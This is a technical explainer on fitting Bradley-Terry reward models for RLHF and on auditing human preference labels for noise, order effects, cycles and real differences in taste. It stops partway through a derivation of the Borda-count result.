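# Reward modelling of subjective preferences with the Bradley-Terry model

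## How the Bradley-Terry model turns comparisons into rewards

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to measure how good the response is. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's judgements of what it writes. People compare responses, developers fit the reward model to these comparisons, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to produce responses the reward model scores highly. Researchers call the language model in this last step the policy. The reward model scores responses in place of people because the algorithm needs far more judgements than people could supply.

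Some tasks don't need a reward model because a program can check the result, as with a sum or a piece of code that has tests. Other questions have no right answer, so developers rely on preferences. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives the examples of which poem is better, which explanation is clearer and which tone is kinder. People usually find it easier to pick the better of two poems than to score either one, but the algorithm needs a number.

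Reward modelling usually turns comparisons into rewards with the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo devised it in the 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to train game-playing programs and simulated robots from people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied the model to text to train OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons.

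Reward models of this kind are still the standard way to provide rewards in RLHF, according to *Open Rubric System* (2026). *RRC* (2026) divides mainstream reward models into this kind and generative reward models, which produce their judgments as text.

### The formula, the loss and the gradient

Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model sets the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

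$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The exponentials turn any score, even a negative one, into a positive strength, and each response's probability of winning is proportional to its strength. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r(x,y_1)}$ gives the form on the right, which depends only on the difference between the scores. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns this difference into a probability. Statisticians call a function that does this a link function.

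Suppose two bedtime stories written for the same prompt score 2 and 1. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368) = 0.73$, so the model predicts that the first story wins 73% of the time. Each further point of difference multiplies the first story's odds of winning by about 2.7. The Elo scale that chess federations use has the same formula in different units, and a difference of 1 here is about 174 Elo points.

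Fitting runs the formula in reverse. A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that says which one the annotator preferred; the two are then the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$. The score gap is $d = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the loss by maximum likelihood: the best parameters are those that make the observed labels most probable. Taking logarithms and flipping the sign gives a quantity to minimise, averaged over all comparisons:

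$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(d).$$

This is logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. The gradient, with $\theta$ for the parameters of the reward model, is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Each training step moves the parameters against the gradient, which raises the chosen score relative to the rejected one. The weight $1-\sigma(d)$ is the probability the model gave to the option the annotator rejected. If the annotator picks the higher-scoring of the two stories, the weight is 0.27. If the annotator picks the other, the gap is −1 and the weight is 0.73, so the surprising label produces a step almost three times as large.

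| Score gap | Predicted probability of the label | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The weight shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so a single label keeps pushing the two scores apart throughout training unless opposing labels push back. If 100 people judge the two stories and 73 pick the first, the pushes balance at a gap of 1, where the 73 labels each push the gap up with weight 0.27 and the other 27 each push it down with weight 0.73. With enough votes on one pair, the score gap settles at the logarithm of the odds in the vote.

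The size of an update depends on both the weight and the gradient of the score gap itself. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed that this gradient grows with the distance between the network's internal representations of the two responses. Two near-identical responses therefore produce a weak update even when the model ranks them wrongly. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the reasoning pairs lay closest together and got the weakest updates. Rescaling each pair's loss by that distance improved accuracy on those pairs, in some settings by more than 5%. Two drafts of a story that differ in one well-judged sentence would also produce a weak update for this reason, though Xie and colleagues did not test that case.

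### What the scores leave open

Nothing in the loss sets the level of the scores. Stories that score 102 and 101 give the same 73% as stories that score 2 and 1, because the added 100 cancels in the subtraction:

$$\sigma\big((r(x,y_1)+c(x)) - (r(x,y_2)+c(x))\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

The constant $c(x)$ can differ from prompt to prompt. If annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, their labels carry no information about whether a story that scores 4 is better of its kind than advice that scores 2. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predicted preferences, so the InstructGPT team shifted all scores to make responses written by its own labellers average zero. The unit is fixed, however, because doubling both story scores turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2 and raises the predicted preference from 73% to 88%.

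The reinforcement learning step maximises the average reward minus a penalty of $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the solution: the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt again changes nothing, but the size of the gap between two rewards matters a great deal. Suppose the starting model would write two stories equally often, and their rewards differ by 1. At $\beta = 1$ the best policy writes them in the ratio 73 to 27, the same ratio as the voters' preferences. At $\beta = 0.1$ it writes the higher-reward story about 22,000 times as often as the other.

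Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy without a separate reward model. It starts from the relation between a reward and the policy that maximises it under a KL penalty. Solving that relation for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The prompt term cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference, so the loss depends only on the probabilities that the policy and the starting model assign to the responses. Developers can minimise this loss directly on the comparisons, without reinforcement learning. DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry model, so it makes the same assumptions about people.

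### Choice under noise

The logistic curve follows from a simple model of imperfect judgement. In this model, each response has a fixed utility $r$. A judge perceives that utility plus random noise, drawn independently for each response and each judgement, and picks whichever response seems better. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a long right tail, for which the probability of a value below $t$ is $\exp(-e^{-t})$.

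Write $a = e^{r_1}$ and $b = e^{r_2}$. The perceived value of the second response falls below $t$ with probability $\exp(-b e^{-t})$, and the perceived value of the first has density $a e^{-t}\exp(-a e^{-t})$. The first response wins whenever the second falls below it, so the probability of a win is the product of the two, summed over every possible $t$:

$$P(\text{first wins}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} a e^{-t} \exp\big(-(a+b)e^{-t}\big)\,dt = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

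That is the Bradley-Terry formula. Equivalently, the difference between two independent Gumbel noises follows a logistic distribution, and $\sigma$ is its cumulative curve. Hamilton and colleagues trace a psychological rationale for the Gumbel shape to work from 1967. If an impression consists of many small stimuli and the judge responds to the strongest, the impression tends towards a Gumbel distribution for many common kinds of stimulus. If the judge responds to their average instead, it tends towards a Gaussian, or bell curve.

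The Gaussian version is older. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed it in 1927 to scale things such as handwriting specimens and children's drawings. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, allowed each specimen its own amount of noise, $s_1$ or $s_2$, and allowed a correlation $\rho$ between the two noises in one judgement. With $z$ for the point on the standard bell curve that matches the observed win rate, the difference in scale value is

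$$S_1 - S_2 = z\,\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\rho s_1 s_2}.$$

Thurstone's general model has too many unknowns to solve, so he worked through five cases with progressively stronger simplifications. Bradley-Terry corresponds to the simplest, Case V, which assumes zero correlation and equal noise levels.

In practice the two fits are usually very similar, but they differ when the reward gap is large. If both curves give 73% at a gap of 1, then at a gap of 5 the weaker response wins about once in 150 judgements under the logistic curve and about once in 1,000 under the Gaussian. Neither curve allows much for annotators who click the wrong button. To account for such errors, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however large the gap.

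The noise in the model can be interpreted in two ways. Thurstone's basic case was one observer who judges the same pair many times and doesn't always give the same answer. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out the interpretation that RLHF usually relies on, in which each annotator is perfectly consistent and the randomness comes from which annotator gets the pair. The formula is the same for both, so 73% could mean that one person picks an option 73% of the time or that 73% of annotators prefer it. Thurstone was wary of moving from one interpretation to the other, and thought the bell curve was a safe assumption for a group of judges only "if the group is not split in some curious way".

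### The assumptions, and how to test them

Fitting the model to labels on stories or advice assumes four things about the labellers. Collecting more labels is enough to test each assumption.

1. Each response has one score, whoever judges it and whenever. Have two groups of readers, say fans of horror and people who avoid it, judge the same pair many times. The win rates should match, apart from chance.
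2. The noise is independent and equally large for every response. Find two responses that split the judges evenly. Each should then beat any third response equally often.
3. Preferences are transitive: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. The model also predicts by how much, because the odds multiply. If A beats B in 70% of judgements and B beats C in 60%, A should beat C in 78%.
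4. The other responses in view have no effect. People who see only A and B should favour A at the same odds as people who pick from A, B and C.

Equal noise is the least obvious of these assumptions, and Thurstone's companion paper, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, gives a hypothetical case where it fails. Two handwriting specimens, B and C, have the same average excellence, but judges agree closely about B and differ widely about C. Judges comparing B with C split evenly. Against a worse specimen, A, however, B might win 90 or 95% of the time and C only 70 or 80%. In Bradley-Terry terms, those rates put B 2.2 to 2.9 points above A and C only 0.8 to 1.4 points above A, but the even split between B and C requires their scores to be equal, so no set of scores fits all three rates. Thurstone thought equal noise was a safe assumption for lifted weights but an unlikely one for English compositions,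 which are much closer to what a language model writes.

Some failures of independence are harmless. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both responses, but a shift common to both cancels when the judge compares them. Contrast effects are more harmful, because a brilliant response can make the other look worse than it would alone.

Transitivity does not depend on the logistic curve. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, show that a family of models based on score differences, including Thurstone's, satisfies strong transitivity. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Changing the link function therefore does not let the model represent circular preferences.

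The assumption that the odds between two responses don't depend on which others are available comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce, whose 1959 choice axiom also leads to the Bradley-Terry formula. The standard counterexample involves a commuter who is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus. If the bus company adds an identical blue bus, the axiom implies that the commuter will drive only a third of the time, although a duplicate bus is no reason to drive less than before. Near-duplicate responses raise the same problem, and the InstructGPT labellers, who ranked up to nine responses at once, may well have encountered some.

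*From Approximation to Emergence* treats the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation and does not claim that human values are "literally scalar or logistic". This is a fair defence of the formula, but it leaves open how good the approximation is for a given set of labels. Checking this with the tests above requires repeated judgements of the same responses, which preference datasets seldom contain.

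### Rating players and scoring unseen text

Chess federations and chatbot leaderboards compare the same players or models many times. Chatbot Arena is a public site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. When Sun and colleagues wrote, it had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. The analyst needs one score per model, estimated from thousands of results, and never has to score a model that has not been compared.

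In reward modelling, by contrast, the "players" are individual responses, and annotators typically compare each one with a single other response, once. That gives $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ responses, but the theoretical minimum for estimating $N$ separate scores grows like $N \log N$. The classical fit fails on such data because it needs a chain of wins and losses connecting all the players, and a response that has won its only match has no finite best-fitting score. Even if the fit worked, it would score only the responses in the dataset, and the policy will write new ones.

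The solution is to predict a player's score from the player's features. Statisticians did this as early as 1973, calculating scores as weighted sums of known characteristics. For a reward model, the feature is the response's text. Developers take a trained language model, which turns text into a list of numbers, and add a small linear layer that maps those numbers to a single score. The same parameters score every response, so each comparison shifts the scores of all responses that the network represents similarly. Sun and colleagues proved that a simple network of this type recovers the true preference probabilities as comparisons accumulate. The proof assumes that a sufficiently smooth true reward function exists and that training comes close to the best possible fit.

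So the network has to generalise across both texts and people. In the InstructGPT project, reward models trained on four groups of labellers predicted the choices of a fifth group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. Lambert notes that developers usually train on the data for only one pass, because these models overfit easily.

When each pair has only one label, no single pair can show a win rate like 73%. The network gets that figure by generalising across many pairs that it represents in similar ways, and in about a quarter of them the annotator went against the overall pattern. Some of those annotators made a mistake and others really did prefer the response they chose, but the loss has no term that separates the two cases.

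## Checking whether disagreement is error or taste

The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't separate mistakes from real differences in taste, so developers have to tell them apart by checking the labels before fitting a model. They also have to look for weak preferences that change from day to day. The fitted model's accuracy is a poor warning sign. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the chosen and rejected labels on 10% of a model's training comparisons, and the model's test accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

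An audit needs a few hundred comparisons drawn at random from the data. With 300, the measured share of split votes will usually be within 6 percentage points of the true share.

1. Have at least four people label each comparison and say how strongly they prefer their choice. Offer "about the same" as an option, since a scale without a midpoint, such as the eight-point one Lambert describes from Anthropic's early work, forces a direction. Store every label separately, with the annotator's identifier, the on-screen order and the time.
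2. Compute agreement corrected for chance, and count opposite choices separately from ties.
3. Show each response first to half the annotators and second to the other half.
4. Several days later, give the same annotators some of the same comparisons again. Reverse the order in only half of these, so that order effects and changes of mind can be told apart. Mix in a few pairs of identical responses as catch items.
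5. For some prompts, take three responses and collect labels on all three pairs.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two annotators who flip coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two people would reach if they labelled independently at their usual rates:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Annotators who agree on 70% of pairs, where chance alone gives 50%, have a kappa of 0.4.

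Graded labels need a weighted version, because "A much better" is closer to "A slightly better" than to "B much better". Number the five options 1 to 5. Let $O_{ij}$ be the share of cases in which one annotator picks $i$ and the other picks $j$, and $E_{ij}$ the share expected by chance. Quadratic weighted kappa is

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}.$$

Two opposite "much better" labels count 16 times as much as a tie against a slight preference.

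A low kappa doesn't show why people disagree. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), pairs of people who compared research ideas gave the same verdict only 44% of the time, but they gave opposite verdicts just 10% of the time. In most disagreements, one person preferred an idea and the other called a tie, which is a much smaller problem for a reward model than an even split between opposite preferences.

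High agreement can also mislead. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that strain shared by a whole workforce could push everyone's choices the same way, and that agreement checks would miss this effect. They offer this as a hypothesis and have not measured it. Timestamps take little space to store, though, and let developers compare labels made early and late in a shift.

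### Asking the same person twice

Comparing how often people agree with each other with how often each person repeats their own earlier choice helps separate error from taste. If everyone had the same tastes and differed only through momentary noise, two people would agree as often as one person makes the same choice on two occasions. If people agree with themselves much more often than with each other, their differences are stable. The delay between the two occasions matters because annotators who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are.

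*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people compared responses to their own ChatGPT queries, then repeated the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had first called a response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, but with so few repeats, the difference could be chance.

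Noise on this scale alone can cause a lot of disagreement. If each judgement has an 80% chance of matching the person's usual preference, two independent judgements agree 68% of the time, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Four annotators with identical tastes and that much noise would be unanimous on only 41% of pairs. Finding at least one dissenter on most comparisons is therefore weak evidence that tastes differ, until the dissenters vote the same way when asked again.

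Some of the instability comes from people who have no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined PRISM, a dataset of chatbot responses that people rated on a scale up to 100. They found 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical prompt and response differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, or answers with no underlying opinion. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because such an answer can seem balanced or evasive. Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases for their inconsistency,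 so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

Catch items identify annotators who aren't reading. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rating the similarity of two responses gave identical pairs the top score in 46 of 48 judgements. However, Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent ratings even among people who had passed attention checks.

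Written justifications, even fluent ones, are poor evidence of a firm preference. Wu had 50 people choose between two responses and then, on some trials, showed them the one they had rejected and asked why they had picked it. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and some praised details found only in the response they had rejected. Because Wu made the swap after the choice, the experiment doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary.

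### Swapping the order

Suppose story A wins 88% of the time when it appears first and 50% when it appears second. The log-odds are about 2 and 0. Half their sum, 1, is the preference for A, and half their difference, also 1, is the advantage of appearing first. If developers randomise the order and then ignore it, A wins 69% of the time overall, but a score gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% win rate, so the preference looks weaker than it is. If one system's responses always appear first, its scores include the whole advantage of appearing first.

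People sometimes favour an option because of its position. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which Wu recounts, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

Recent measurements mostly concern language models that compare two responses in place of human annotators. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) splits a model's scores into a content part and an order part in the same way. Across 8,552 comparisons, the order part was on average 1.5 times as large as the content part. Models differ in which position they favour. According to *Writing-Zero* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured the first response 60% of the time, while the team's own judge at first leaned towards the second. In *Direct Advantage Regression*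 (2025), agreement with human labels rose from 63% to 69% when the human-preferred response was placed second instead of first.

The size of the order effect varies even more. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a judge scoring 75.8 on an instruction-following benchmark with the responses in one order and 29.6 in another. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) reports 15,000 rankings of five responses, in which the response in each position ranked first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, close to the 20% expected with no order effect.

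No standard correction covers this range, so developers have to run each judge with the responses in both orders. The check matters most for closely matched responses, where *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest. A standard reward model has no position bias because it scores each response alone, but it can still be trained on labels that are biased this way.

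### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) examines individual annotators' labels from two datasets that had previously released only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons, each labelled by four of 189 annotators, who could call one response slightly or significantly better or declare a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 comparisons, each with three to five annotators from a pool of roughly 1,000. The HelpSteer2 annotators rated each response separately from 1 to 5, and the paper treats a one-point difference between the two responses' ratings as a slight preference and a difference of two or more as a significant one.

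A comparison counts as diverging if annotators favoured opposite responses and at least one preference was more than slight. In MultiPref, 39% of comparisons diverged, as did 24% in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, which means squared disagreement was only 27% and 39% lower than expected by chance.

The team then read samples of diverging comparisons and sorted the causes into ten categories. One comparison could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

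| Cause | What annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | How cautious to be | 16% | 0% |
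| Capabilities | Whether to attempt the task or declare it impossible | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Two refusals | How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

In one example of disagreement over taste, the prompt asked for a refried-bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", and both responses were plausible nonsense verse. The safety and refusal rows depend heavily on the prompts, and MultiPref took some of its prompts from a collection designed to provoke harmful answers.

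Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste and interpretation rather than error. The table gives this conclusion limited support. Three of the authors assigned the causes by reading the responses, and they agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). They also did not ask annotators to judge the same pairs again. Annotators can split over two responses of different lengths without any of them having a stable preference about length.

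### Standard reward models on split votes

Zhang and colleagues also trained Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, once on majority labels and once with every annotator's label as a separate example, and tested them on held-out comparisons. The table shows the average probability that each model assigned to the response it scored higher, so 0.5 would mean no preference.

| Test comparisons | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
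|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most annotators called a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was slightly more confident about pairs where annotators' preferences diverged than about pairs where they agreed. Training on all labels lowered confidence for both groups but left it almost the same in each. On HelpSteer2, confidence was higher for the agreed pairs, as it should be, but only by three or four points.

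A figure of 0.66 for diverging pairs is reasonable, since the Bradley-Terry model should give a response a probability of 0.75 if three of four annotators prefer it. But pairs without opposition, which should be close to 1, scored hardly any higher. Keeping every label is therefore not enough to make a standard reward model detect annotator disagreement on text it hasn't seen.

The size of the score gap didn't help identify split votes either. Zhang and colleagues measured this with AUROC, here the chance that a random diverging pair has a smaller gap than a random agreed pair. The Bradley-Terry models scored 0.44 to 0.49, where guessing gives 0.5. A model that predicts a spread of scores for each response did better. A language model prompted to act as judge also failed to distinguish diverging pairs from agreed ones. It named a winner in 73.8% of MultiPref's diverging pairs and 73.1% of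 its agreed pairs, so it can't replace several human labels in the audit.

### Cycles among three responses

If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no single set of scores can match all three preferences. But some of these cycles occur by chance. If an annotator flips a coin for each of the three pairs, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a cycle appears a quarter of the time. Annotators who fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly also produce them. If A scores one point above B and B one point above C, a single vote per pair gives a cycle about 13% of the time.

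The direction of the cycles is more telling than their number. Write $p_{AB}$ for the probability that A beats B. Under the Bradley-Terry model the odds around the loop multiply to one, so

$$p_{AB}\,p_{BC}\,p_{CA} = p_{BA}\,p_{CB}\,p_{AC},$$

and independent votes should produce cycles equally often in both directions. A clear excess in one direction counts against the model.

Amos Tversky set out to produce such an excess in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. A disc showed the odds without numbers, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky expected people to ignore these small differences and take the larger prize, but to choose the better odds when the odds were far apart. He screened 18 students for this pattern and had the eight who showed it choose between every pair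 20 times over five weeks.

Six of the eight students had cyclic majorities, all in the predicted direction, and five of the six were statistically significant. One student chose each gamble over its neighbour with better odds at least 75% of the time, but chose the first gamble over the last only 15% of the time. A reader comparing advice could use a similar rule, taking the warmer answer unless the other is clearly more accurate. Tversky selected both the gambles and the students to produce cycles, so his experiment shows that people can have cyclic preferences but doesn't show that they often do.

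*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) questions whether a cycle in someone's pooled choices means that their preferences are inconsistent. In its example, an academic adviser prefers the alumni centre to the library, the library to the coffee shop, and the coffee shop to the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. She picks whichever is nearest to where she is teaching that day, so her ranking is consistent on any one day and the cycle appears only when the days are pooled.

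If every choice comes from some consistent ranking, however the rankings vary, the probabilities must satisfy

$$p_{AB} + p_{BC} - p_{AC} \le 1.$$

The adviser's choices give exactly 1. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found that violations of this rule were rare, occurring about as often as expected by chance. Michael Birnbaum objected to their assumption that a person draws a ranking separately for each choice. His *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011) contrasts this with a model in which people keep one set of preferences through a block of trials and make occasional errors. Repeated comparisons help distinguish these models because they show how often people contradict themselves.

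The adviser's case matters for reward modelling even if no individual has true cycles. If three annotators take the place of her three teaching days and rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB, their majority vote forms the same cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that no reward model can then reproduce the majority's choice on every pair. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) similarly explains cycles in language models' own choices as a mixture of several consistent orderings.

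Direct evidence of intransitivity is still limited. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested Llama 3 models as evaluators on two preference datasets and found an intransitivity rate of 10.8% in the 8-billion-parameter model's overall judgements. Noisy choices between closely matched responses could produce a rate of that size, so an audit should collect several labels per pair and test the proportions. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) provides a way to test whether majority preferences are free of cycles, whereas most earlier tests could only look for violations.

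### When other options change the choice

Adding an option can also change the preference between two existing options, A and B. In the decoy effect, which Joel Huber and colleagues described in 1982, the added option is clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B, and it makes people more likely to choose A. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) defines the effect as a full reversal of the original preference. For example, adding a slightly clumsier draft of one story might make the better draft more attractive than a rival story in another style.

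*DeepHalo* (2026) represents such effects by adding terms to the utility of option $j$ in a set $S$:

$$u_j(S) = v_j(\varnothing) + \sum_{k \in S,\, k \ne j} v_j(\{k\}) + \cdots$$

The Bradley-Terry model keeps only the first term. A decoy $k$ that favours $j$ has $v_j(\{k\}) > 0$.

Models used as labellers may respond to added options differently from people. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) added options to text-classification questions for a commercial model. Adding a near-copy of an existing option changed the model's top choice on 15% of all items and 31% of contested ones. Adding an option similar to a wrong answer lowered the probability of that answer, which is the opposite of the decoy effect.

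This matters most when annotators rank many responses at once and developers turn the ranking into pairs. If the win rates differ when annotators see some of those pairs alone, developers should collect the rest of the data as isolated pairs.

### Discard, keep or rewrite

| Result of the audit | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| An annotator fails catch items, or picks the same side of the screen whatever it shows | Inattention or habit | Discard that annotator's labels |
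| People reverse their own choices, mostly where the preference was slight | Weak preference | Keep the labels and treat the pair as close to a tie |
| People repeat their choices in both orders and contradict one another | Taste | Keep every label, with the annotator's identifier |
| Choices change with the wording, or annotators understand the criterion differently | Ambiguous question | Rewrite it and collect new labels |

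A minority label is worth checking for a mistake when the question has a right answer, but being in the minority is not itself a reason to discard it. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) describes a study in which wiring experts judged which of two situations in an aircraft was riskier. The researchers measured the experts' reliability using cycles, in which A is judged riskier than B, B riskier than C, and C riskier than A. This measure makes sense for wiring faults, but a cycle among three poems may come from combining the labels of readers who each have a consistent ranking.

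Filtering by consistency also changes whose views count. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators gave ratings 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Nobody has yet shown that this kind of filtering produces a better reward model, so developers who filter should compare the results with and without it.

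Dropping weak preferences also has a drawback. After its repeat test, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only the "much better" labels, which left 291 of 821 judgements. These are probably cleaner, but a reward model that uses only clear preferences is trained on no examples of two responses that people find about equally good.

Rewriting the question is the right response when annotators interpret it differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Repeat tests won't reveal this difference, because each annotator can answer consistently when asked again. Developers can instead ask annotators what they understood by the word, or ask about each quality separately. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, people rated form and meaning separately, and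 their ratings correlated at 0.69 for form but only 0.45 for meaning.

Sometimes the prompt needs the extra detail. One HelpSteer2 user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. One response described the server's virtues in the first person, and the other produced a command prompt. If annotators still disagree after learning that the user wanted to practise typing commands, the disagreement is more likely to be taste, and their labels should stay.

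## What a single score learns from people who disagree

After an audit, developers may still have labels from people who consistently want different things. A standard reward model gives each response one score, so fitting it combines the opposing labels, using a voting rule called the Borda count. Anyone who uses the standard loss adopts this rule, whether or not they know it.

### Hidden context

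Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model. This includes the annotator's identity, momentary noise and the instructions the annotator was given. In half of HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, annotators chose the more helpful response, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both halves gets no input indicating which instructions the annotators were following.

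The utility $u(y,z)$ of a response $y$ depends on a hidden variable $z$. The labels show only $p(a,b)$, the share of cases in which $u(a,z)$ exceeds $u(b,z)$, with ties counted as half.

Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel part of HH-RLHF so that the prompt wouldn't indicate whether responses were judged on helpfulness or harmlessness. They then trained reward models on the helpfulness half, the harmlessness half, and both together, and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of jailbreaks, the harmlessness model for 4%, and the combined model for 25%. The combined model was also worse than the helpfulness model at predicting which response people found more helpful (68% against 73%).

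### The Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count if annotators compare every pair of responses equally often, labels are unlimited and the scores can take any values. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it is preferred to each of the others. In an election, Borda count gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it.

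The proof starts from the minimum of the loss, where the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For response $a$ this means

$$\sum_{c \ne a} \sigma(r_a - r_c) = \sum_{c \ne a} p(a,c).$$

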